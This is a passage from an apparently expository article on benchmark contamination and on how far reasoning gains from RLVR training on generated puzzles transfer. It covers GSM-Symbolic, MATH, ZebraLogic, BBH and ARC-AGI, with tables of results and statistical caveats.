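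Gemma-2-9b's drop did not depend on number size, and the researchers attribute it to patterns learned from training data. With the usual examples, the model scored 69.0 percent on the original questions and 61.1 percent on the new versions. When the examples were divided into sections, it scored 72.0 and 71.2 percent. The gap shrank mainly because the model improved on the new versions, so the drop seems more likely to reflect sensitivity to the prompt than memorized answers. Llama-3-8B's results are less informative because, with the reworded examples, it often gave no answer and its score on the originals fell from 55 to 21 percent.

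### The irrelevant clauses

The irrelevant clauses caused the largest falls. Długosz and colleagues did not examine them, but Ivanova and colleagues did, and found that all 25 models performed significantly worse on questions with the clauses than on the originals. Neither chance nor a small shift in number size can explain these results.

A possible explanation is that some clauses were not clearly irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this idea on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never released, so Opus wrote new ones for 945 regenerated questions. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the new clauses to be irrelevant. One rejected clause stated that three of a basketball player's baskets were later ruled to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the total.

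On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions with clearly irrelevant clauses, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Ambiguity could therefore account for most of the drop on the new set, but the filter may also have removed clauses that were irrelevant but confusing. Filtering with a second model, Opus, kept 36 percent of the clauses instead of 12 percent, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. With only 117 questions, the test could miss a fall of 4 or 5 points.

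At least some of the 2024 failures were plain mistakes. One question asked what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentioned that prices had been 10 percent lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview calculated the total using last year's prices. Stronger models seem less prone to such errors. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 GSM8K questions. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when distracting context was added.

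### Newer models on harder questions

GPT-4o's score barely dropped on GSM-Symbolic's basic versions, so harder questions are more informative for strong models. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that regenerate 115 MATH problems and 115 mathematical problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They made five versions of each problem and adjusted the difficulty by hand. The table shows the percentage solved.

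| Model | MATH originals | MATH versions | LeetCode originals | LeetCode versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 80.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 76.7 | 61.7 | 50.1 |

All 33 models in the study did worse on the new versions from both sources. Hong and colleagues rewrote the LeetCode tasks as mathematics questions, which they think models are unlikely to have seen in training. If leaked MATH problems were the main cause, the LeetCode drops should be smaller, but for these three models they are as large or larger. LeetCode's problems are also public, so the comparison is only a rough control.

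Regeneration can make competition problems harder in ways that are difficult to correct by hand. One MATH problem has a right triangle with shorter sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is exactly 26 and the answer is 5/13. In a new version with sides of 16 and 10, the longest side is √356 and the model must round the answer to 0.85. Problem writers often choose numbers that work out neatly, which a random draw seldom produces. However, Hong and colleagues report no significant increase in calculation errors on the new versions.

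DeepSeek-R1's failures were concentrated in a few problems. It solved all five versions of 98 of the 115 MATH problems, and about half the versions of the other 17. If its 7.5 percent error rate had applied equally to every problem, it would have solved all five versions of only about 78. It was therefore reliable on most of the problems but not on those 17, unless their versions were unusually hard.

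### Repeated tests of a single rule

Regeneration can also show whether a model that passes a test once will pass it again. ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a fixed benchmark of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows several input grids with their outputs, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to another grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) used programs that generate new examples of each rule and tested whether models could use the rule in five ways: write it as a program, judge whether examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4 solved 84.2 percent of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five tests on only 46.6 percent.

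The team then chose 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests, leaving out those with very simple rules, and had it attempt each puzzle ten more times with new examples. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20. Overall, it passed all five tests in 70 percent of the attempts.

Some decline from 100 percent was inevitable, because the team had selected puzzles that the model had already passed, sometimes partly by luck. Beger and colleagues caution that this experiment cannot separate the effect of new examples from randomness in the model's answers. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the effect of randomness. They tested GPT-5.4 ten times on 20 puzzles it had passed, with the random seed fixed, which should keep the examples the same. It passed all five tests in 74.5 percent of the attempts.

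Most of the apparent loss of mastery therefore occurred without new examples. The 4.5-point difference between the two experiments may understate the effect of new examples, because in the first experiment the team reused the model's original program for each rule, so the model could not fail by writing a worse one.

### Which comparisons separate the explanations?

An original score and a regenerated score are not enough to tell why a model did worse. Each explanation needs its own comparison.

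| Possible cause | Useful comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The originals' score with the spread between regenerated sets | The originals' score is within the usual spread |
| Harder versions | The model's drop with that of a model trained before the benchmark was published | The older model drops just as much |
| Leaked originals | Published questions with new private ones, both regenerated in the same way | The drop is larger for the published questions |
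| Fragile skill | Equally difficult versions of one question, with several attempts at each | The model reliably solves some versions and reliably fails others |

Suppose a model's score falls by 8 points when researchers regenerate published questions, and by 5 points when they do the same with comparable private ones. The private questions cannot have leaked, so the 5-point drop must have another cause, such as larger numbers in the new versions. Leaked originals could explain the remaining 3 points of the 8-point drop.

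A difference that small is hard to detect. If each drop has a standard error of 3.4 points with 100 questions, as Phi-3.5-mini's results suggest, researchers would need about 2,000 questions of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The whole GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions. Generating more versions of the same 100 questions would barely help, because each has only one original.

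## How far do gains from training on generated puzzles carry?

Models trained on generated puzzles often do better on problems from other sources. The gains range from zero to more than 20 points. Part of the gain comes from learning to format answers as instructed, which helps on almost any test. Researchers have tested for transfer to new tasks of the same type, other types of puzzle, and published benchmarks. The studies in this section all used RLVR, mostly on small open models.

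### New tasks of the same type

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on several Reasoning Gym tasks from one category, then tested it on a task from the same category that it had not been trained on. They did this for five categories, with 50 test problems and three runs each time. The last column gives the standard error of the gain, calculated as if the 150 answers before training and the 150 after were all independent.

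| Category | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0 | 16.7 | +11.7 | 3.5 |
| Algorithms | 52.3 | 59.7 | +7.4 | 5.7 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7 | 96.0 | +6.3 | 3.0 |
| Cognition | 40.3 | 42.3 | +2.0 | 5.7 |
| Games | 0.0 | 3.3 | +3.3 | 1.5 |

Only the algebra gain is clearly larger than the noise, and arithmetic is borderline. In games, correct answers rose from none to about five in 150. If training had made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The three attempts at each problem tend to have the same outcome, which makes the true uncertainty larger, but using the same problems before and after training makes it smaller.

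The result for each category depends on a single left-out task, which may not be typical. For example, the untrained model already solved the left-out arithmetic task nearly 90 percent of the time, but it scored only 29.6 percent on the arithmetic tasks in the team's next experiment.

### Other types of puzzle

In that experiment, the team trained separate models on algebra, algorithms, logic and games, and tested them on other categories. The table gives the gains in points, with a dash where the team reported no score.

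| Tested on | Before (%) | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
| Games | 8.4 | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |
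| ARC | 6.5 | −2.3 | – | – | −2.2 |

If each score came from only 150 answers, the gains of 13 points or more would still exceed sampling noise, but the small losses on ARC's colored grids and on games could be due to chance.

Learning the answer format could explain some of the large gains. During training, the model received a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for proper formatting, and its reward jumped at the start as it learned the format. The test scores count only correct answers, but the scoring program can miss a correct answer that is badly formatted.

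The model trained on games learned relatively little about games, since its reward levelled off early, yet it gained 21.8 points on algebra. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that skill at satisfying constraints carried over. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to present its answers properly or to work through problems more carefully. Format can't explain everything, though, because the model trained on algorithms learned the same layout and gained 22.3 points on geometry, compared with 6.0 for the one trained on games.

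In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much less transfer to puzzles. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four fields and tested it on all four. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. The puzzle field had 36 other types of generated puzzle from the Enigmata collection. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The table gives the final scores, with gains in brackets.

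| Trained on | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA (%) | Knights and knaves (%) | Enigmata puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3 (+25.7) | 19.6 (+9.0) | 30.3 (+9.0) | 5.9 (+3.8) |
| Science | 62.6 (+20.8) | 36.9 (+27.3) | 25.9 (+3.6) | 3.9 (+2.3) |
| Knights and knaves | 60.6 (+24.2) | 21.5 (+13.4) | 97.7 (+76.6) | 6.2 (+3.4) |
| Enigmata puzzles | 58.4 (+18.2) | 29.2 (+18.5) | 32.9 (+12.8) | 29.0 (+26.7) |

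Only the model trained on knights and knaves puzzles learned to solve them reliably. It scored 97.7 percent at first and 88.1 percent in a later comparison in the same paper, still far above the other models. This skill barely helped it solve Enigmata's puzzles.

On MATH-500, by contrast, all four kinds of training helped. Enigmata puzzles raised the score by 18.2 points, about 70 percent as much as mathematics problems did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training included few puzzles of these kinds but a lot of mathematics, which almost any further training could bring out. The Reasoning Gym results fit this explanation, since the largest gains were in algebra and geometry and games and ARC improved little or not at all.

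The GPQA scores suggest that part of the gain again came from learning to give a usable answer. The model started at about 10 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give one. It was still below 25 percent after training on mathematics or on knights and knaves.

Transfer between puzzles can also be negative. In *PuzzleCraft*, Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on three kinds of puzzles made from photographs. In Jigsaw the model puts shuffled tiles back in place, in PatchFit it picks the missing piece, and in Rotation it judges how far the picture is turned. They tested each trained model on puzzles made from 1,000 new photographs.

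| Trained on | Jigsaw (%) | PatchFit (%) | Rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No puzzles | 25.6 | 21.2 | 53.3 |
| Jigsaw | 36.7 | 21.7 | 33.9 |
| PatchFit | 17.9 | 62.6 | 51.8 |
| Rotation | 25.6 | 20.9 | 70.8 |
| All three | 36.8 | 48.6 | 83.2 |

Training on one type of puzzle never raised the score on another by more than half a point, and training on Jigsaw lowered the Rotation score by 19 points, far more than sampling error could explain. Training on all three types together raised every score. The model trained on this mix scored higher on Rotation than the model trained on Rotation alone, even though its training set had only 10,000 Rotation puzzles, compared with about 83,000.

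### Separating puzzle skill from learning how to answer

One way to estimate the effect of format is to train two versions of the same model, one that already follows instructions well and one that does not. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this with the "base" version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has learned only to continue text, and the "instruct" version, which was trained further to follow instructions. They trained both on several kinds of material, including Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The table shows the resulting ZebraLogic scores.

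| Training material | Base version (%) | Instruct version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 31.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 21.5 | 29.7 |
| Countdown | 21.1 | 29.4 |
| Programming | 31.2 | 32.1 |
| Knights and knaves | 30.7 | 17.9 |
| Logic grid puzzles | 34.6 | 36.2 |

The base version improved by more than 20 points on ZebraLogic whatever it trained on. Programming problems helped it nearly as much as logic grid puzzles, even though the benchmark consists entirely of logic grids. In most cases, training did little more than bring it close to the instruct version's starting score. It had probably learned to follow the instructions and finish with a readable answer.

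The instruct version could already do this, and training on logic grid puzzles raised its score by 4.7 points, about twice the standard error. That gain is a better estimate of how much puzzle skill carried over than the base version's gain of 34 points. Results for base models, including those of Yang and colleagues, probably overstate the transfer of reasoning for the same reason.

### How a single format can do harm

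Training on the logic grid puzzles helped the instruct version with ZebraLogic but lowered its Countdown score from 24.4 to 2.5 percent. There were only 2,400 of these puzzles, from the website Logic Puzzle Baron, and training was set to go through them 25 times. The Countdown score rose at first and then fell, which suggests overfitting.

Li and colleagues tentatively blame the puzzles' fixed format. In every puzzle, the model fills in a grid, and training rewards only what helps it do that. Later updates can therefore weaken other ways of working, such as trying out different sums, without lowering the training score.

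Other features of the training set could have contributed. The website's puzzles came without solutions, so the team used answers from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and some of those answers may have been wrong. The model earned partial credit for incomplete grids, but on the other materials it earned credit only for fully correct answers. Separating these causes would require training on the same puzzles in several formats.

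Adding a second type of puzzle prevented the damage. After training on both the logic grids and knights and knaves, the instruct version scored 30.3 percent on Countdown, higher than before any training. Training on knights and knaves alone had lowered its ZebraLogic score from 31.5 to 17.9 percent, but training on both raised it to 36.6 percent.

A model can also become dependent on the prompt template, the fixed text around each question that specifies how to set out the reasoning and answer. Li and colleagues trained the instruct version on knights and knaves with one template and tested it with others. With the training template, it solved 99.1 percent of these puzzles and 73.2 percent of MATH-500. With Qwen's usual template, it solved 62.7 percent of the puzzles and 1.8 percent of MATH-500. The MATH-500 score probably fell because the answers no longer appeared where the marking program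 looked for them. The model had not forgotten its mathematics, since it could solve most of the same questions with the training template.

The order of training matters as well. Yang and colleagues' model scored 88.1 percent on knights and knaves after training on them alone. It scored only 63.8 percent after training on science, then mathematics, then knights and knaves, but 95.4 percent after training on all three mixed together.

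### Gains on published benchmarks

Stojanovski and colleagues also trained two 3-billion-parameter models on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks, then tested them on GSM8K and MATH.

| Model | Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 | +9.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.7 | +0.5 | 1.6 |
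| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 45.1 | 46.2 | +1.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 77.1 | 77.6 | +0.5 | 1.6 |

Only Qwen's gain on MATH exceeds the noise. It is also the hardest to interpret, because Qwen2.5's training data probably included many MATH problems, and even training with random rewards has raised the models' scores.

The two benchmarks also differed in their prompts. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples, which show a model what form its answer should take, and the MATH prompts included none. A model that had learned only the form of the answer would therefore improve more on MATH. Llama gained little, so learning the form can't fully explain the results unless Llama already answered in the right form.

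In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of worked examples directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write puzzle generators and answer checkers, kept 418 that passed their quality tests, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 16,000 of the resulting puzzles. They tested the model on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a fixed benchmark with 23 kinds of reasoning task.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
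|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 75.2 | +9.3 |
| One | 67.1 | 71.9 | +4.8 |
| Three | 70.4 | 73.2 | +2.8 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so even the smallest gain is unlikely to be chance. But three examples alone raised the untrained model's score by 4.5 points, so they could account for about half of the 9.3-point gain. The team also chose topics for the generators by showing Claude one problem from each BBH task and asking for keywords. The keywords were only a word or two long, so they could not have leaked answers, but they steered the training towards the benchmark's subjects.

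The same model improved from 11.2 to 14.3 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a more difficult successor. Always giving the most common answer to each kind of task would score 13.1 percent. On the 2024 AIME, its score rose from 9.8 to 14.0 percent, little more than one extra problem out of 30.

The gains from Jeddi and colleagues' picture puzzles also depend on how the test asks for an answer. When the prompt told their model to reason before answering, Jigsaw training raised its average on six image benchmarks from 72.9 to 75.7 percent. Without that instruction, the untrained model already scored 74.9 percent, and Jigsaw training raised this only to 75.2. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from recovering accuracy that the untrained model lost when told to reason first. The gain also depended on the training method. With a standard method, Jigsaw raised the 72.9 percent average by only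 half a point. The rest came from giving more weight to useful puzzles and rewarding reasoning that agreed with the final answer.

Stronger evidence of transfer comes from a model that had already been trained extensively on reasoning, and so had less to learn about how to answer. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) started with ProRL-1.5B-v2. Its developers had trained it for more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems, until it almost stopped improving. Zeng and colleagues then trained it on puzzles from 400 generators they had written by hand. After about 1,100 more GPU hours, its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours added only 0.49 points.

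The model had been trained far more on mathematics and programming than on these puzzles, so the comparison suggests that new kinds of problem can help when more training on familiar kinds no longer does. However, the team used a single model supplied by other researchers for the continued training, so the comparison does not show how much the difference would vary with the training seed.

Zeng and colleagues ran a second comparison with OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had been trained on worked solutions but had no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning. Training on the 400 generators produced scores about two points higher on average than training on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. The generators led to higher scores in programming and general reasoning, and even on the AIME mathematics problems the two were about equal.

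In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more specific skill transfers, namely working out unknown rules by experiment. In their puzzle games, the model must draw a path across a grid without being told which paths are allowed, so it has to submit attempts and learn from the rejections. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 such games and tested it on four outside benchmarks that also involve finding rules or testing hypotheses.

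| Benchmark | What it measures | Gain (points) | Does the 95 percent interval exclude zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Decoding unfamiliar ciphers | +4.8 | Yes |
| WILT | Choosing experiments that rule out hypotheses | +2.3 | Yes |
| PhysGym | Discovering physical laws by experiment | +3.4 | Its lower end is at zero |
| Failing-to-Falsify | Choosing tests that could disprove one's own hypothesis | +6.1 | No |

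The average gain was 4.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.1 to 6.2. The largest gain is the least certain, but the other three average 3.5 points. Knowledge of the answer format is unlikely to explain the gains, because these benchmarks look very different from the grid games and the model trained with its separate thinking mode off but took the outside tests with it on. The interval describes one trained model, so another training run could give a different result.

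### Does a wider variety of generators help?

A single generator can produce unlimited puzzles. To test whether adding more generators still helps, Zeng and colleagues trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of their generators. Each larger set included all the smaller ones, and the rest of the training was the same. They then tested the models on 2,500 puzzles from 50 other generators. All four did better as the number of training generators increased.

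The same team wrote the test generators, so the training and test puzzles probably have similar wording and layout. A model that practises on 256 generators has more chances to learn those patterns as well as more general skills. The gains on outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence that variety improves reasoning.

He and colleagues also tested how variety in the training puzzles affected scores on BBH, an outside benchmark, and got a less regular result. They kept the total at about 16,000 puzzles and varied the number of generators. The model scored 71.2 percent with 25 generators, 69.9 with 100, and 75.2 with 400. They drew each set of generators at random, so the particular generators in a set may matter as much as their number.

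Accurate checking also mattered, because a large and varied collection of puzzles is less useful if many of its answers are wrong. When He and colleagues replaced the programs that check answers with answers Claude had worked out in words, the model scored only 68.8 percent on BBH.

Difficulty needs to suit the model too. RLVR compares several answers to the same puzzle, so the model learns nothing from a puzzle when all its answers are right or all are wrong. Zeng and colleagues start each generator at its easiest level and add a harder one whenever the model gets at least 90 percent of the current hardest level right. When they trained on 256 generators, this method gave better results on the 50 unseen generators than drawing from a fixed range of difficulties, even though that range covered every level the models had reached.

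Sampling more answers to each puzzle is another way to extend training, but it may do little for transfer. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, describe the average reward during training as if it were a weight on a spring:

M·e″ + C·e′ + K·e = √(D/G)·ξ

Here e is the gap between the current average reward and the level where it settles, and e′ and e″ are the gap's rate of change and acceleration. M, C and K represent inertia, friction and the pull towards that level. The right-hand side is random noise. D sets its strength, ξ is a random fluctuation, and G is the number of answers sampled per problem. Because G appears only in the noise term, a larger G should make training steadier without changing its average course.

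Ghosh and colleagues tested this on three models with two values of G. They trained the models on GSM8K's fixed problems and measured transfer on eight other mathematics benchmarks. Average performance followed about the same course for both values of G, in training and on the other benchmarks. The experiment doesn't show whether this also holds for transfer from generated puzzles.

### How much depends on the starting model?

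The same puzzles can produce a large gain in one model and almost none in another. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to expand a collection of 400 puzzle generators to 953, adding puzzles with new rules instead of just new numbers. They then trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on these puzzles, the base version and one that had already learned to reason at length before answering.

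| Benchmark | Base, before (%) | Base, after (%) | Reasoning version, before (%) | Reasoning version, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 80.8 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.8 | 17.3 | 71.7 | 74.1 |
| BBH | 60.9 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 10.1 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 31.1 |

The base version gained 20 points on MATH-500, but the reasoning version gained no more than 2.4 points on any benchmark. It had almost no room to improve on MATH-500, but it gained only 1.1 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where it had plenty of room. The reasoning version apparently already had much of the ability that the base version gained from the puzzles.

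Zeng and colleagues' 3.37-point gain shows that an extensively trained model can still benefit, but their starting model was much smaller and weaker than the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B. The two results suggest that models that already reason well are more likely to gain a few points than 20.

The starting model also seems to matter more than how closely the test resembles the training puzzles. Training on knights and knaves raised the scores of Yang and colleagues' model by only 3.4 points on other logic puzzles, but by 24.2 on the competition mathematics in MATH-500. Jigsaw training made Jeddi and colleagues' model worse at judging rotated pictures while improving its average on outside image benchmarks. A model's earlier training may have left it close to solving some problems unlike the puzzles, so that a little practice at reasoning or answering is enough. Similarity still matters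 when the model has no such background, as with knights and knaves.

Most of the models trained in these studies have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, but Ning and colleagues trained one with 27 billion. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B the same way, but it did not improve even on the training games, so it had no new skill to transfer. Its smaller size may be the reason, although the two models also belong to different Qwen generations.

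Even the larger model remained far behind the leading ones after training. On 17 private games with new rules, training raised the number of levels it solved from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. Anthropic's Fable-5 solved 414 without this training, though it was allowed to think at length and the trained model was not. A model that is already this good at finding rules might gain less from the same games, as the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B did from logic puzzles. Or it might gain more, because it would succeed often enough to earn useful rewards.

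## When does a fixed benchmark test transfer?

A fixed benchmark tests transfer only if the model hasn't trained on the benchmark's training problems or on others made to resemble them. For example, MATH tests transfer for a model trained on Reasoning Gym's puzzles, but not for one trained on MATH's training problems.

### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much a model gains from training on the test problems themselves. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another, the "oracle", on its test problems. They then scored both copies on the test problems and calculated the *Oracle Performance Gap* (OPG):

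OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle

P_oracle is the oracle's accuracy and P_train is the other copy's. If the oracle scores 80 percent and the other copy 60 percent, the OPG is 25 percent.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning, the alternative to RLVR here, trained the model to imitate prepared answers. DeepScaler contains about 40,000 mathematics problems, and HeadQA consists of questions from Spanish medical exams.

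| Benchmark | Before training | RLVR, training problems | RLVR, test problems | Supervised, training problems | Supervised, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 35.5 | 52.2 |

With RLVR, training on the test problems brought almost no advantage over training on the training problems. The OPG on MATH was −0.05 percent, compared with 34.6 percent for supervised fine-tuning. In the first version of the study, from October 2025, Chen and colleagues reported MATH scores of 74.8 percent after RLVR on the training problems and 74.4 percent after RLVR on the test problems.

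The supervised results are a weak comparison because supervised training mostly made the model worse. Even after training to imitate answers to MATH's test problems, the model scored 64.2 percent on them, down from 68.8 before training. For both this model and a smaller one, the supervised oracle's HeadQA score is identical to the untrained model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

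### Has the benchmark failed, or has the method worked?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks can no longer measure generalization in models trained by reinforcement learning. They argue that the test problems are so similar to the training problems that seeing the test problems in advance makes no difference.

A method that taught the skill perfectly would also have an OPG of zero. A student who has properly learned fractions from one worksheet will do as well on a second worksheet as a classmate who practiced on it. An OPG of zero could therefore mean either that the test contains nothing new or that the method generalizes well to new problems of the same kind.

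The way RLVR works somewhat supports the second explanation. The model is not given the correct answer, only feedback on whether its own attempts were right. It can therefore learn the answer to a test problem only if some of its attempts already reach that answer, and Chen and colleagues sampled just five per problem. Training on test problems this way gives the model much less information about them than training it to imitate their solutions would.

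Much of the gain may also have come from bringing out skills the model already had. Training on a tenth of the MATH training set raised the model's MATH score to 73.6 percent, almost as high as training on the full set did. On HeadQA, a tenth of the training problems produced 20.7 of the 23.0 points gained, but on GSM8K a tenth produced only 0.4 of the 3.3 points.

Leaked problems could also explain the MATH result. If Qwen2.5's original training data included the test problems, as other evidence suggests, they weren't new to either copy. Chen and colleagues reject this explanation because both copies did better than the original model, but further training can also help a model use answers it has memorized. Their results for Llama-3-8B are more convincing because researchers have found little sign of leaked MATH problems in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The two copies of Llama-3-8B scored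 43.75 and 43.82 percent.

Average scores can hide memorization of hard problems. When the team trained the Qwen model only on problems from the highest of five difficulty levels, its accuracy on those problems rose from 52 to 64 percent. In a related experiment, training raised accuracy on new problems from that level only from 50 to 52.5 percent, or one more problem out of 40. RLVR therefore seems able to fit a model to its training problems, at least when they are difficult.

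These benchmarks still separate some models. After the same training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.0 percent on MATH and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.6 percent. Whichever explanation is right, we can't tell from these scores how either model would do on problems unlike those in MATH.

### Moving away from the training problems

Chen and colleagues tested this by varying how closely the test problems resembled the training problems. They clustered 44,785 problems from the four benchmarks by meaning, using the kind of numerical representation that Spiesberger and colleagues used to find duplicates. They trained models by RLVR on 2,000 problems from the center of one cluster. They then sorted the rest into five equal groups by distance from those problems and drew 80 test problems from each group. The table shows the change in score, in points.

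| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues interpret the negative scores as evidence that narrow training does harm elsewhere. But on a test of 80 problems, a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. If training changed the outcome on only those two, and each change was equally likely to go either way, both would go in the same direction half the time, so this would be no evidence of harm. If training also changed other outcomes in both directions, a gap of at least two problems would be even more likely to arise by chance. The smaller model's loss of 3.75 points is three problems, and three such changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

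The steady decline with distance is more convincing than any single figure, though the two models' results are not independent because both answered the same problems. In the October 2025 version, the decline was steeper, from +17.5 points in the nearest group to −2.5 in the farthest. But the model also had more room to improve on the nearest problems, since before training it solved 28.75 percent of them and 47.5 percent of the farthest.

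The team also changed the rules of MATH problems. One altered problem asks for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0, but requires adding and subtracting before multiplying and dividing. The numerator becomes 3 × (0 − 2) = −6, so the answer is 3. The model used the ordinary rules and answered 1. Its accuracy was 74.8 percent on ordinary problems and 41.2 percent on altered ones. Three reviewers judged about 93 percent of a sample of the altered problems to be unambiguous, so unclear wording explains little of the drop. The low score shows that the skill is limited, but the paper gives no score for the untrained model on these problems, so we can't tell whether training on MATH made the model more or less flexible.

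### How a benchmark stops testing transfer

A test no longer measures transfer when developers train a model on its published training problems or on imitations of the test. GSM8K and MATH both come with training problems that developers can use, and Flamant and colleagues trained on imitations of ZebraLogic.

Repeatedly using the test to choose between models has a similar effect. Suppose a team makes 20 equally good versions of a model and tests each on 1,000 problems. If the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest will be about 2.8 points above the average. Flamant and colleagues' training runs had a standard deviation of 6.7 points on ZebraLogic, so the best of 20 would score about 12.5 points above the average. Most of that would be a real advantage on ZebraLogic, but the chosen model might be no better than the others at different puzzles.

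In their experiment with new problems from each difficulty level, Chen and colleagues chose the saved version of each model that scored highest on the test set, then reported that score. This selection could account for a good part of the larger model's gains, which averaged at most 2.5 points.

Finally, a benchmark can become too easy to distinguish between models. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores up to November 20, 2026, has ten entries tied at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in a series of reasoning benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, tie at 96.5 percent on that test. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44 percent and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55 percent, though some of that difference may reflect how each was tested.

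### How ARC-AGI keeps its tests private

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of colored-grid puzzles like those in Beger and colleagues' study. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of games with no stated rules or goals. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the series, divides the tasks into three sets.

| Set | Who has access | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research and development |
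| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the companies whose models it tests while a test is running | Official scores for commercial models |
| Private | A few trusted people | Ranking competition entries |

The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives record scores only for the semi-private and private sets, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination. To test a commercial model, the ARC Prize organization has to send the tasks to the company's servers. It requires companies to agree not to keep the tasks but acknowledges that some may leak over time, so it plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

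Another way to check for leaks is to track the difference between public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a model may do better on those than their difficulty alone would suggest. If the difference shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. This check becomes less useful as scores rise, because a model that solves nearly every task will have similar scores on both sets whether or not anything has leaked.

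ARC Prize considers the public tasks easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 but harder in ARC-AGI-3. It accepts a new score from an outside submission only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

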